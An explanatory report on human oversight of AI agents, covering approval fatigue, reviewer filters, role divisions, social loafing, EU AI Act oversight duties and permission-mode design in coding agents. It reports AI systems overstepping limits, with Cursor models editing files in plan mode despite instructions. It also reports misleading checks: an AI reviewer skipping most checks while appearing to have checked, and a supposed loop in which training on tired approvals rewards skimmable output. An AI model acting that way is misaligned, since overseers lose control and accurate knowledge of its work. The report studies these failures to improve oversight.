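Approval fatigue means that people check requests less carefully as they are asked for approval repeatedly. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit or hurry as much as growing trust.

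Hospitals had this problem long before AI agents existed. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and high doses, and doctors override most of the warnings. Many overrides are sound, for example when the patient has taken the interacting drugs together for years. But doctors dismiss trivial and vital warnings with the same click, and after many trivial ones they have less reason to read the next. Adding a warning about a rare danger can therefore make doctors less attentive to the others.

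Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this argument in a simulation. It used 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them chosen to be hard to judge, and a filter that either allowed an action or sent it to a reviewer. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes for the first C reviews, then gets 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%:

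reliability at review n = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (n − C)), for n above C

When C was 25 and the reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. The best setting sent the reviewer 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Below that share, the filter itself allowed too many dangerous actions. With a reviewer who tired later (C = 50), the best share to send rose to 72%.

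Turan assumed that reviewers tire in this way, so the simulation shows the effects of such fatigue but is not evidence that real reviewers behave like this. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers missed five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

A rough calculation with Anthropic's figures shows the size of the possible gain. Suppose an agent at the retailer attempts two harmful actions a day among hundreds of harmless ones, and both come up after the fiftieth prompt. A reviewer who must approve everything, and by then catches 5%, stops:

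2 × 0.05 = 0.1 harmful actions a day

That is one every ten days. Now suppose a filter forwards 80% of harmful actions in a short list, and the reviewer, still fresh, catches 17% of those:

2 × 0.80 × 0.17 = 0.27 harmful actions a day

With the filter, the reviewer stops nearly three times as many harmful items, even though a fifth of all harmful items never reach the reviewer. A filter increases the number of catches if the share of harmful items it forwards, multiplied by the reviewer's catch rate on the short list, is greater than the catch rate on the full list. If a filter forwards 80% of harmful items, the catch rate must rise by more than a quarter. For example, a support team that catches 60% of wrong drafts when it reads every draft would have to catch more than 75% of those on the short list.

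The calculation depends heavily on the harmful actions coming late. If they came at the same points as the planted commands in Anthropic's experiment, the reviewer of the full list would catch 13.6%, or 0.27 a day, the same number as with the filter. The filter would then spare the reviewer hundreds of prompts without stopping any more harmful actions. With either timing, the filter and the reviewer together let through about 1.7 of the two harmful actions a day. If the filter instead blocked everything it flagged, and a person then released the harmless actions, it would stop up to 1.6 of the two, minus any harmful ones the person released by mistake.

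Yan tested whether people block more unwanted actions when they have fewer to review, and found no improvement. In the experiment, 113 US adults from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve every action and blocked 59.6% of the unwanted ones. A second group reviewed only 10 actions, including all 7 unwanted ones, because a model had automatically allowed the other 8. This group blocked 53.9%. The difference is small enough to be chance. Eighteen prompts in a few minutes were probably too few to tire anyone, so a filter may help only when people face far more requests.

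A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They saw about 11 prompts on average and blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and usually approved the action when prompted. They had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. Yan could not establish why this group approved more than the others, and all three groups reported feeling in control. A retailer that sets refunds to "ask" still leaves each decision to the person who answers the prompt.

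### Approving less and interrupting more

People can also supervise a system by watching it work and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that Claude Code users do this more as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among more experienced ones. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's instruction and the agent's stopping.

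Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to monitoring the work as a whole, and argues that regulators should not require approval of every action. Other explanations are possible. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push newcomers towards manual approval. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been different from other users to begin with.

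The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns also doesn't measure how many errors users caught. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17% of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting.

Watching a system and interrupting it when needed works best when a person can still repair the damage. Developers, for example, can test code before releasing it. Anthropic cautions that the shift to this kind of oversight may be slower in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Only 0.8% of actions in its data from other companies' agents appeared irreversible, but its example of such an action was sending an email to a customer. The retailer's support system would mostly send emails if it were allowed to act alone,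 so the retailer cannot rely on interruption as developers do.

### Sorting cases by harm, reversibility and visibility

The right option depends on how much harm an error would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether the reviewer could recognise it. An organisation should settle the first two in advance for each type of action or subject, because individual reviewers may not weigh them reliably. In Yan's experiment, 12 of the 34 people asked to approve every action let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet. The same number let it buy $12 of travel insurance, but only 7 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. People may have thought the timesheet was worthless, but permanence alone did not make them more cautious. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action can be undone.

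A reviewer's ability to recognise an error depends partly on what they see. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient is right and the file name looks ordinary, but the file contains the raw invoices, which the user could not discover from the request alone.

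Eighty volunteers each reviewed 12 requests to approve an action, half of them unsafe. People who saw a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Those who saw its exact details approved 43.3%, and those who also saw the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps approved 32.5%. A fourth group saw the same facts reorganised around a plain statement of the consequence and approved 24.2%, though the difference between the last two groups could be due to chance. Compared with the short description, the consequence statement raised the typical decision time from 16 to 33 seconds and lowered approval of legitimate requests from 91.7% to 85.8%. Real reviewers will probably miss more unsafe requests, since these are much rarer in daily work.

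Most deployed systems show people something closer to the short description. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that the typical prompt is a raw command on a single line. Systems show the most information when they ask people to approve plans or changes to files. This may partly explain why Claude Code's users reject many more plans than prompts, since a plan gives them something they can judge.

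Poor approval prompts also encourage people to turn prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do to the user's files; some reports involved both. Because these figures count only accidents, they do not show how often either practice leads to one.

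For the retailer, the sorting might look like this:

| Case | Harm if wrong | Can staff undo it? | Can a reviewer recognise the error? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing a ticket under a heading | A short delay | Yes | Easily | Automatic, with a random sample afterwards |
| Reply that gives a delivery date | An annoyed customer | Only by apologising | Yes, from the order record | Automatic comparison with the record; a person reads any mismatch |
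| Large refund | Lost money | Rarely | Yes, from the order and the refund policy | A person approves each one |
| Changing addresses on 300 orders | Many lost parcels | Until the parcels leave | In the plan, but hardly order by order | A person approves the plan, then checks a sample before dispatch |
| Whether a product is safe for someone with an allergy | Serious injury | No | Not without specialist knowledge | A specialist writes the reply |

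In the table, only large refunds need individual approval. The list of cases that need it has to stay short enough for the available reviewers to read each one properly. Staff also need to know which arrangement currently applies to each kind of case, or they may assume that someone else is checking.

An approval step is least useful for the allergy question, even though the possible harm is severe enough that requiring one seems natural. A support reviewer who does not know the product's ingredients can judge only whether the draft sounds plausible. The retailer could put the manufacturer's ingredient list beside the draft, which would help with a simple question about nuts. It should send anything harder to someone qualified to answer and block the system from replying.

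## Dividing the work: drafter, reviewer, approver and supervisor

After deciding which cases people must handle, an organisation has to decide who does what. A job title such as "reviewer" does not specify most of this. Four things define a role on a workbench: what the person sees, what they may change, what they may stop and what they are accountable for.

| Role | Sees | May change | May stop | Answers for |
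|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author who uses AI | The task, the sources and the AI's suggestions | Everything | Any suggestion, by ignoring it | The finished text, as if written unaided |
| Editor of drafts | The draft, sometimes with its sources | Wording, and facts where the sources are at hand | Nothing, but can send a draft back | The quality of the text |
| Reviewer | The draft and the records behind it | Errors, or only a list of them | That draft | The accuracy of whatever the check covers |
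| Approver | The finished item and the reviewer's verdict | Usually nothing | Its release | The decision to release it |
| Handler of escalated cases | The full history and the reason for escalation | Anything in the case | The AI's further work on the case | The outcome for the customer |
| Supervisor of several agents | Status, alerts and samples of work | Instructions, permissions and operating mode | One agent or all of them | The results of the whole group |
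| Auditor | Past decisions, logs and sometimes the staff | Nothing | Usually nothing directly | A true account of how well the arrangement works |

Small teams combine these roles. On the retailer's support team, the same person edits an ordinary draft, reviews it and releases it. Software can also make the roles hard to tell apart. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (Wulf, Meierhofer and Hannich, 2025) examines service platforms from Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow, using the vendors' public documentation. Salesforce's tool lets staff send an AI-written reply with one click or edit it first. Either action completes the mandatory approval step, so the log may record a "review" when someone only clicked to send the reply.

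Wulf and colleagues distinguish six arrangements, largely by what prompts a person to get involved. They range from staff doing all the work with AI suggestions beside them to the AI working alone. In the other four, a person has to approve every proposal, carries out a fixed step that the workflow reserves for people, takes over when the AI flags uncertainty, or watches and steps in at will. Escalation misses cases where the model is confidently wrong, so someone other than the person handling escalated cases has to look for them.

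### From operator to observer

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles for the user of an agent. The model, tools and request are the same for each role. The user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

As an **operator**, the user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report when asked and completes lines of code. As a **collaborator**, the user edits a plan that the agent has drafted and splits the work with it. Perhaps the agent does the reading and the user does the data analysis. The user can take over at any time, for instance if the agent starts inventing references.

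A **consultant** gives advice while the agent does the work. The agent asks which literature to explore further and whether its references look reliable. The user can comment, pause the agent or request changes, but cannot edit the report directly. For an **approver**, the agent displays its plan without waiting for comments and chooses its own sources and data. It contacts the user only when it needs something, such as a password or approval of the report format it has chosen. An **observer** gets the finished report, an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

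Suppose one of the datasets is unreliable. The operator chose it and may know its faults, and the collaborator would work with it during the analysis. The consultant might hear about it if the agent's questions covered the datasets. The approver in this example gets a question about bullet points, and the observer would have to find the dataset in the log.

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision separate from its capability, so designers can require even a very capable agent to consult its user. They consider the operator role well suited to high-stakes expert work and the approver role to tasks with many low-stakes decisions. They leave open how to stop approvers from rubber-stamping.

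A review team has to adapt the scheme before using it. The scheme's "user" is whoever made the request and presumably wants a good answer, whereas a reviewer in a queue did not ask for the draft and will never use it. The scheme's "approver" also does less than the approver in the table above, who has to release each item.

Feng and colleagues also suggest a way to find out how much human involvement an agent needs. Testers first run the agent alone, then add approvals, then consultation, and so on until it reaches a chosen success rate. This would show a designer how much help is enough from an attentive person, but a tired reviewer may be less attentive.

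### One insurance letter, two divisions of labour

A life insurer uses a model to read application forms, propose a monthly premium and draft the letter to the applicant. One applicant wrote that she gave up smoking eight years ago. The model records her as a smoker, and the draft quotes €62 a month when the correct premium is €38.

One way to divide the work is a relay, in which an editor passes each letter to a reviewer, who passes it to an approver. An auditor later checks a sample of the letters.

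| Person | Opens the application form? | What they may assume |
|---|---|---|
| Editor | No, only the letter | The reviewer checks the facts |
| Reviewer | No, only the letter and the model's case summary | The summary matches the form |
| Approver | No, only the premium and the reviewer's tick | The tick covers the premium |
| Auditor | Yes, for 1 letter in 100 | Daily staff have caught most errors |

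All three people who handle the letter before it goes out can do their jobs conscientiously and still miss the error. The reviewer compares the two documents and finds no discrepancy, because the model wrote both from the same misreading. If three people each caught half of all wrong letters independently, only one in eight would get past them all (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). Here their checks are not independent, and this error will almost certainly reach the applicant. The auditor will find it only if her letter is in the 1% he or she checks, and by then the applicant will have read it.

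Under the other division, one underwriter, the person who sets a policy's terms, is responsible for the case. The underwriter reads the form and decides the premium before seeing the model's figure. Software compares the two premiums and sends any mismatch to a second underwriter, who also opens the form. The model then drafts the letter from the agreed premium, and the first underwriter reads and releases it.

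The case owner now starts with the form and so has a chance to catch the smoking error. If the case owner reads the form correctly, the two premiums differ and the second underwriter resolves the difference. If the case owner makes the same mistake as the model, the premiums agree and the error goes unnoticed. The case owner may also start to read quickly, assuming that the software will flag any slip. Only one person reads the letter itself, so fewer people could catch a wrong sentence about cancellation rights than in the relay. The arrangement also takes more of an expensive employee's time. That seems worthwhile for a premium that someone may pay for twenty years, but it would not be for a change-of-address confirmation.

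### Whether a second reviewer helps

Engineers use spare components because the probabilities of independent failures multiply. If each of two independent parts fails one time in ten, both fail together one time in a hundred. People who know that someone else is also checking are not independent in this way. They may make less effort, which psychologists call social loafing.

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested 36 participants, nearly all students, in a simulated chemical plant. Alongside two other tasks, participants could check an automated system's diagnoses against the raw data. Some believed they were solely responsible for checking, and others believed a partner was doing the same checks. In about 48 minutes, those working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, compared with 85 for those who believed they had a partner.

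Pairs checked 125 diagnoses, counting any that either partner had checked. Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing fully cancelled the benefit of the second person, because the gain over working alone was not statistically significant. With so few participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. It is fairer to conclude that doubling the number of checkers increased coverage by about 11%, or possibly not at all. The automated system never failed during the session, so the experiment measured how often people checked it, but not whether they would have caught its errors.

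Two later experiments, in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), did include failures. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team score found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and their combined results were no better than one person's. When people expected feedback on their own performance, they did about as well as those working alone, and the pair together did better than one person. An organisation that pays for a second reviewer should therefore record what each reviewer catches and give each of them their own results.

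Adding reviewers may even make review less reliable. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which each added person lowers everyone's individual reliability by about 15%. Teams of two or three are still more reliable than one person, but larger teams eventually become less reliable than one person.

A second reader has more to offer where the work is open to many kinds of criticism than where there is one right answer, as with a smoking history, where a second reader helps only by opening the form. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of scientific papers from Nature-family journals. A second human reviewer made only 25.8% of the criticisms that the first had made, and an AI as second reviewer made 27.1%. Two AI reviewers repeated each other about six times as often as two people did. One person and one AI will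 probably notice a wider range of problems than two AIs, at least in work like this.

People can also put in less effort because they rely on an AI reviewer that has checked nothing. When Lijo told an AI reviewer, truthfully, that 2% of drafts contained errors, the reviewer skipped the check about three-quarters of the time. That may have been reasonable given the costs in its instructions, but a person who sees the label "AI-checked" is likely to assume that a check took place. The workbench should therefore show which records the AI reviewer opened.

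### Blame without control

In the relay, the approver's name is on the record when the applicant complains, but the approver released the letter without access to the form that would have revealed the error. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, Elish argues, the nearest human operator in an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

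One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which the operators took much of the blame. A control-room light had led them to believe that a valve was closed, when the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

Not everyone who takes the blame for an AI error is in a moral crumple zone. The lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell could have looked up the invented cases and had instructions to do so. A designer can check whether each person has the information, time and authority to prevent the failures they answer for. If the insurer's approver has 200 letters a day to review and no access to the forms, the insurer should either change those conditions or make someone else answerable for the premium.

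Removing responsibility altogether would probably make checking worse. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. This fits the finding about individual feedback. Accountability seems to help when people can act on it by checking, which the approver in the relay cannot do.

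### Engineers who no longer read the code

Roles have changed most among software engineers at AI companies. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report using AI to write at least 75% of their new code. By Anthropic's own measure, its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output.

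Some engineers now do little reviewing either. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying he barely looks at raw code any more. Another OpenAI researcher reported having no real choice but to have one copy of a model read what another had produced. These are individual remarks from companies that are probably well ahead of most employers. Bodkin and colleagues also found a broader sign of the change in leading open-source AI projects, where the amount of code has grown while human reviewers write fewer comments per line.

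In the table's terms, these engineers began as authors, became reviewers and are becoming supervisors of several agents, but they still answer for the code. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers use rules of thumb to cope with the trade-offs of overseeing agents. Research on experienced developers has identified two risky ones: relying on an agent's plan to predict what it will do, and assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

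### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their view, a person has to know the work, follow what the agent is doing and question it to supervise it well. But agents produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, so people fall back on quick approvals. They also do less of the underlying work themselves, so their skills fade, as Bainbridge expected of plant operators. Current products make this worse, according to the paper, because their designers measure speed and completed tasks and treat oversight as a separate matter.

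Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat approvals as a sign that a system has done well. If tired reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training on those approvals could teach the system to produce more of it, which would make careful review even rarer.

The evidence for skill loss is suggestive. Mitchell and colleagues cite as initial evidence a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker brain connectivity. Shen and Tamkin's 2026 experiments, which Bodkin and colleagues summarise, had a stronger design. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned developers to learn a new programming library with or without AI. Those with AI understood the library less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and were not significantly faster on average.

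But those developers failed to acquire a skill, which is different from an expert losing one. Both studies looked at people using AI for their own tasks rather than reviewing its output all day. The studies support the worry about new staff better than the general claim that overseeing wears people out.

One objection Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to follow as they happen. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This explains why adapting is hard, but does not show that people fail to do it. Anthropic's finding that experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often is at least compatible with some adaptation.

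Mitchell and colleagues also partly agree with the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they point out that explanations can be wrong or can steer people towards the AI's answer, and that no interface makes up for an exhausted or unqualified reviewer. They answer the objection that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary by saying that nobody has demonstrated such systems and that current rules require oversight anyway.

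A more practical objection comes from the Claude Code experiment. Preserving human skill at a particular check matters less if software outperforms people at it by as much as it did in that experiment. The skill still matters where a person knows something the software doesn't, such as what the customer meant, or where someone has to judge whether the software is working.

AI can also spread skill. Wulf and colleagues cite a study of more than 5,000 customer-support staff whose productivity rose by 15% on average when an AI assistant gave them suggestions based on how the best performers worked. The study measured that gain while staff were using the assistant, so an employer can't tell from the figure alone how they would perform without it.

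### Rotation and unaided practice

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that employers rotate them between tasks or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Rotation also gives people a rest from approving things. These are proposals drawn from research on automation, and an employer would have to find the right amount of unassisted work and rotation by trial.

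The cost is easy to estimate. If the insurer's underwriters need 20 minutes for an application without AI and 5 minutes with it, doing one application in ten unaided raises the average to 6.5 minutes:

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 6.5

That adds 30% to working time, and one in twenty would add 15%. New underwriters should probably start with a much larger share, since the experiments with developers suggest that people learn less when AI helps them from the beginning.

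Practice will not help reviewers much if they are rewarded for approving. Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and to keep oversight away from anyone who gains when the AI's output is approved. At the insurer, a salesperson on commission should not release premium letters.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a way to test whether people still understand their work. An independent auditor chooses a piece of work at an AI company and asks the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance, much as in a thesis defence. They pass if, between them, they understand all the important parts. If they don't, work on that piece stops until they do. The insurer could do this on a small scale by asking an underwriter to explain, from the application form alone, why a letter quotes a particular premium.

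### What EU law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk systems listed in Annex III include those used for recruitment, credit checks, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The rules would therefore cover the insurer's premium model, but probably not the retailer's tool for drafting replies about parcels.

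The provider, which develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, the system must let overseers, as appropriate, understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. It must also let them "remain aware" of automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions do not prevent this bias, so awareness is a modest goal. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for focusing on providers and not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias.

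The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires deployers, the parties using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk as defined in the Act, and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must inform affected workers before using such a system at work.

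The article doesn't specify a number of training hours and leaves deployers free to organise the work. Teams tend to point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. A chart of the relay would show three people between the model and the applicant but omit the fact that none of them could open the form.

Article 14 requires a second person only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify the identification before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The evidence on social loafing supports keeping the two checks separate, and a second signature from someone who has seen only the first would be a poor way to meet the requirement.

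Neither article applies yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed both when it took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. A separate duty to support the AI literacy of staff who work with these systems already applies (Data Protection Report, 2026).

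The high-risk rules will cover systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly after it. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. A private insurer that puts its premium model into service in November 2027 could therefore keep using it without meeting either article's requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly.

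## Showing which mode the system is in

People can carry out their roles only if they know what the system is allowed to do at that moment. Suppose the retailer's support system has two modes. In "Drafts only", nothing reaches a customer until someone presses Send. In "Routine replies", the system sends its own answers about parcels ten minutes after drafting them, unless somebody stops it. A reviewer who doubts a delivery date might leave the draft open while they ask the warehouse. That is sensible in "Drafts only", but in "Routine replies" the system could send the customer a wrong date before the reviewer gets back.

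A mode error is an action that would be right in the mode a person thinks the system is in but is wrong in the mode it is actually in. Mode indicators are meant to prevent these errors.

### What people need to know

"Drafts only" answers one question about the system. Staff may need the answers to four:

| What staff need to know | Possible wording on the workbench | What can happen if they get it wrong |
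|---|---|---|
| Does the system suggest or act? | "Sends routine replies after 10 minutes" | A doubtful draft goes out while the reviewer checks it |
| What may it do without asking? | "Refunds up to €20 need no approval" | Someone waits for a request that never comes |
| Is it using test or live data? | "Training copy: no real customers" | A trainee cancels a real order |
| Is it running on a fallback? | "Order records unavailable since 14:10" | A reviewer trusts a delivery date that has no record behind it |

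A fallback is a reduced way of working that a system switches to when something fails. It is easy to overlook because nobody on the team chose it. A draft international code for autonomous ships treats this as a safety matter. Under the code, as described in *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025), a ship that leaves the conditions it was designed for must enter a predefined fallback state and notify the crew and the operator.

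Some fallbacks make a system ask for approval more often. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, pauses after its automated check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in total, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A developer who left it working overnight may find it waiting for an answer in the morning, which delays the work but does no damage.

### Where mode errors come from

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman treated mode errors as a kind of slip, which *Design rules based on analyses of human error* (1983) defines as a case where the person's intention was right but the result did not match it. Typing a password with Caps Lock on is an example. Norman's remedy was better feedback. According to the summary in *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules*, designers should make the state of the system clear and unambiguous and show which options are available. In *The "Problem"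 of Automation* (1989), Norman also blamed industrial accidents on poor feedback rather than on automation itself.

An automated system can keep acting in the wrong mode with nobody touching it, whereas Caps Lock does nothing until somebody types. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, Sarter and Woods studied people who supervise such systems and argued that flexible technology gives them more work. Supervisors have to choose a mode for each situation, know how each one works, and keep track of which is active and what the automation is doing in it. Designers who add modes without supporting this extra work create new opportunities for error.

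According to *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a mode error occurs only when a person has lost track of the mode and the system interprets the same input differently in different modes. A designer can therefore help people keep track of the mode or make each button do the same thing in every mode. The second approach is more dependable because it works even when nobody is paying attention.

Reviewers may need to know more than the name of the mode. NASA's *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* traces mode problems to misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how the system behaves in it, and being unable to predict what will happen next. A reviewer at the retailer might read "Routine replies" correctly without knowing that a reply offering a €5 voucher counts as routine. A better banner would help only if it included that rule.

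### What happened in the cockpit

A 2007 study tested how well professionals keep track of modes. Twenty experienced airline pilots flew a one-hour scenario with several difficult events involving the automation, in a full Boeing 747-400 simulator. The researchers recorded what the pilots did, tracked their eye movements and examined their understanding of the automation.

The pilots watched basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than the displays that showed how the automation was set. They often did not check that a mode they had selected was active, or notice when the automation changed modes on its own. In other cases, they looked at the mode display but did not think about it enough to understand what the aircraft would do. The study attributed these problems partly to displays that showed too little about the automation and partly to gaps in the pilots' knowledge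 of complex modes.

These were experienced people and the mode was always displayed, so the study is good evidence that putting the mode on the screen does not ensure that people take it in. The study did not compare different displays, so it can't show which design would have worked better.

People working through a review queue probably overlook mode indicators much as pilots do. A reviewer is mainly focused on the draft, as a pilot is on the flight, and a banner at the top of the screen is outside that task. Automatic mode changes are likely to be at least as easy to miss in an office as in a cockpit, because office workers don't expect software to change what it is allowed to do.

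Reviewing AI differs from flying with an autopilot in other ways, some of which favour the reviewer. Most reviewers can stop work and look up what a mode means, and software can hold an email until someone confirms it, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying. But pilots train for years on a fixed set of modes, while an AI system's supplier can change its modes with a software update. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the older research concerned trained operators of automation with fixed functions, and that people now delegate open-ended tasks to AI agents in ordinary language. Most importantly, a working autopilot follows the mode it is in, but a language model that has only been instructed to stay in a mode may not.

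### Claude Code's six modes

Claude Code shows its current permission mode in a status bar. Anthropic's documentation lists six:

| Status bar | What happens |
|---|---|
| "manual mode on" | Claude asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network |
| "accept edits on" | Claude edits files in the working folder without asking, and can also move or delete them |
| "plan mode on" | Claude explores and writes a plan, but should not edit the source code |
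| "auto mode on" | A second model reviews risky actions and blocks some |
| "don't ask on" | Claude Code refuses anything that would otherwise need the user's approval |
| "bypass permissions on" | Nearly everything runs with no prompt and no check |

Two of the labels could easily mislead. "Accept edits" also approves the ordinary delete command within the working folder, which a user might not expect from the name. "Don't ask" is a restrictive mode for automated jobs with nobody present to answer, though its name sounds like permission to go ahead. It shares a double-arrow symbol with "bypass permissions", the least restrictive mode, while manual and plan modes have a pause symbol. The symbols separate modes partly by whether work will stop for the user, so a person who reads the arrows as a measure of how much Claude may do will be wrong about "don't ask".

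Users change mode by pressing Shift+Tab. From manual mode, the first press switches to accept edits mode and the second to plan mode. If auto mode is available, a third press switches to it without asking for confirmation. If the user has enabled bypass permissions, that mode comes between plan mode and auto mode.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for several groups of customers, except those who had already set their own default. A session that starts in auto mode needs three keypresses to reach plan mode, because the first leads to manual. A developer who had learned to press twice would now land in accept edits and believe that Claude was only planning, when it could change and delete files. The status bar would show the right mode, but people who have made the same two keypresses hundreds of times have little reason to look. Claude Code shows a notice the first time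 this default starts a session in auto mode, and in the terminal the notice appears only once.

Approving a plan also changes the mode. When a plan is ready, the user can approve it and switch to auto mode, approve it and review each edit, or keep planning. The user therefore gives one answer to two questions, whether the plan is good and how closely to supervise the work. In a session that started with permissions bypassed, the option that normally switches to auto mode switches to bypass permissions instead, and its label gives the mode's name in capitals. The capitals help, but someone who always picks the same option may not read the label.

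Shift+Tab causes another problem. In plan mode, pressing it leaves the mode if no approval prompt is open, but approves the plan if one is. With the prompt open, a user who wants to leave without approving has to press Esc first. The prompt appears when Claude finishes planning, and the user does not control when that happens. If a developer decides to abandon the plan and presses Shift+Tab just as the prompt opens, Claude starts carrying out the plan. This sequence has both ingredients of a mode error, but it is predicted from the design, and how often it happens in practice is unknown.

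Snowflake, a data company, uses a simpler design for its coding agent. According to Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode*, Shift+Tab switches between two modes: Agent, which can change things, and Plan, which can only read. To carry out a plan, the user clicks a button labelled "Build", which switches back to Agent mode and starts the work. One click still both approves the plan and leaves Plan mode, but the label makes it hard to mistake approving the plan for only leaving the mode. If the agent tries to switch to Plan mode, the user has to confirm in a dialog. This prevents an unexpected switch, though switching to Plan mode only removes permissions.

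xAI's *Plan Mode* shows another way to remove the ambiguity. In xAI's coding agent, Shift+Tab leaves plan mode when the agent is idle, but on the approval screen a different key, q, does so.

### Enforced modes and displayed modes

A mode is enforced if software outside the model blocks forbidden actions regardless of what the model outputs. Otherwise, the mode is only displayed. A label appears on the screen, and the model usually follows an instruction to respect the mode. The two kinds can look identical to the user.

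In Claude Code, "plan mode on" can mean that Claude cannot edit the code or only that it has instructions not to. A developer who examined plan mode in December 2025 expected the editing tools to become read-only, but found them still available, with repeated reminders to the model not to use them (*What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, 2025). According to the current documentation, Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves the plan, except in a terminal session where the user has made bypass permissions available. There, the model still has instructions to plan without editing, but if it tries to edit a file anyway, the edit goes through without a prompt.

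Users of Cursor, an AI code editor, described on its public forum what happens when such instructions fail. These are individual, mostly unverified reports from people who had a reason to complain, so they can't show how common the problem was.

A screenshot described in *Composer 1 agent edits files in Plan Mode* shows plan mode selected and four files edited. A member of Cursor's staff said this was apparently a bug. The user who posted the screenshot added that other models had seemed to understand from the prompt that they should only plan. Another user, in *Plan mode allows editing files still*, found the problem especially bad with one model. The choice of model should not have mattered if the software had blocked edits in plan mode.

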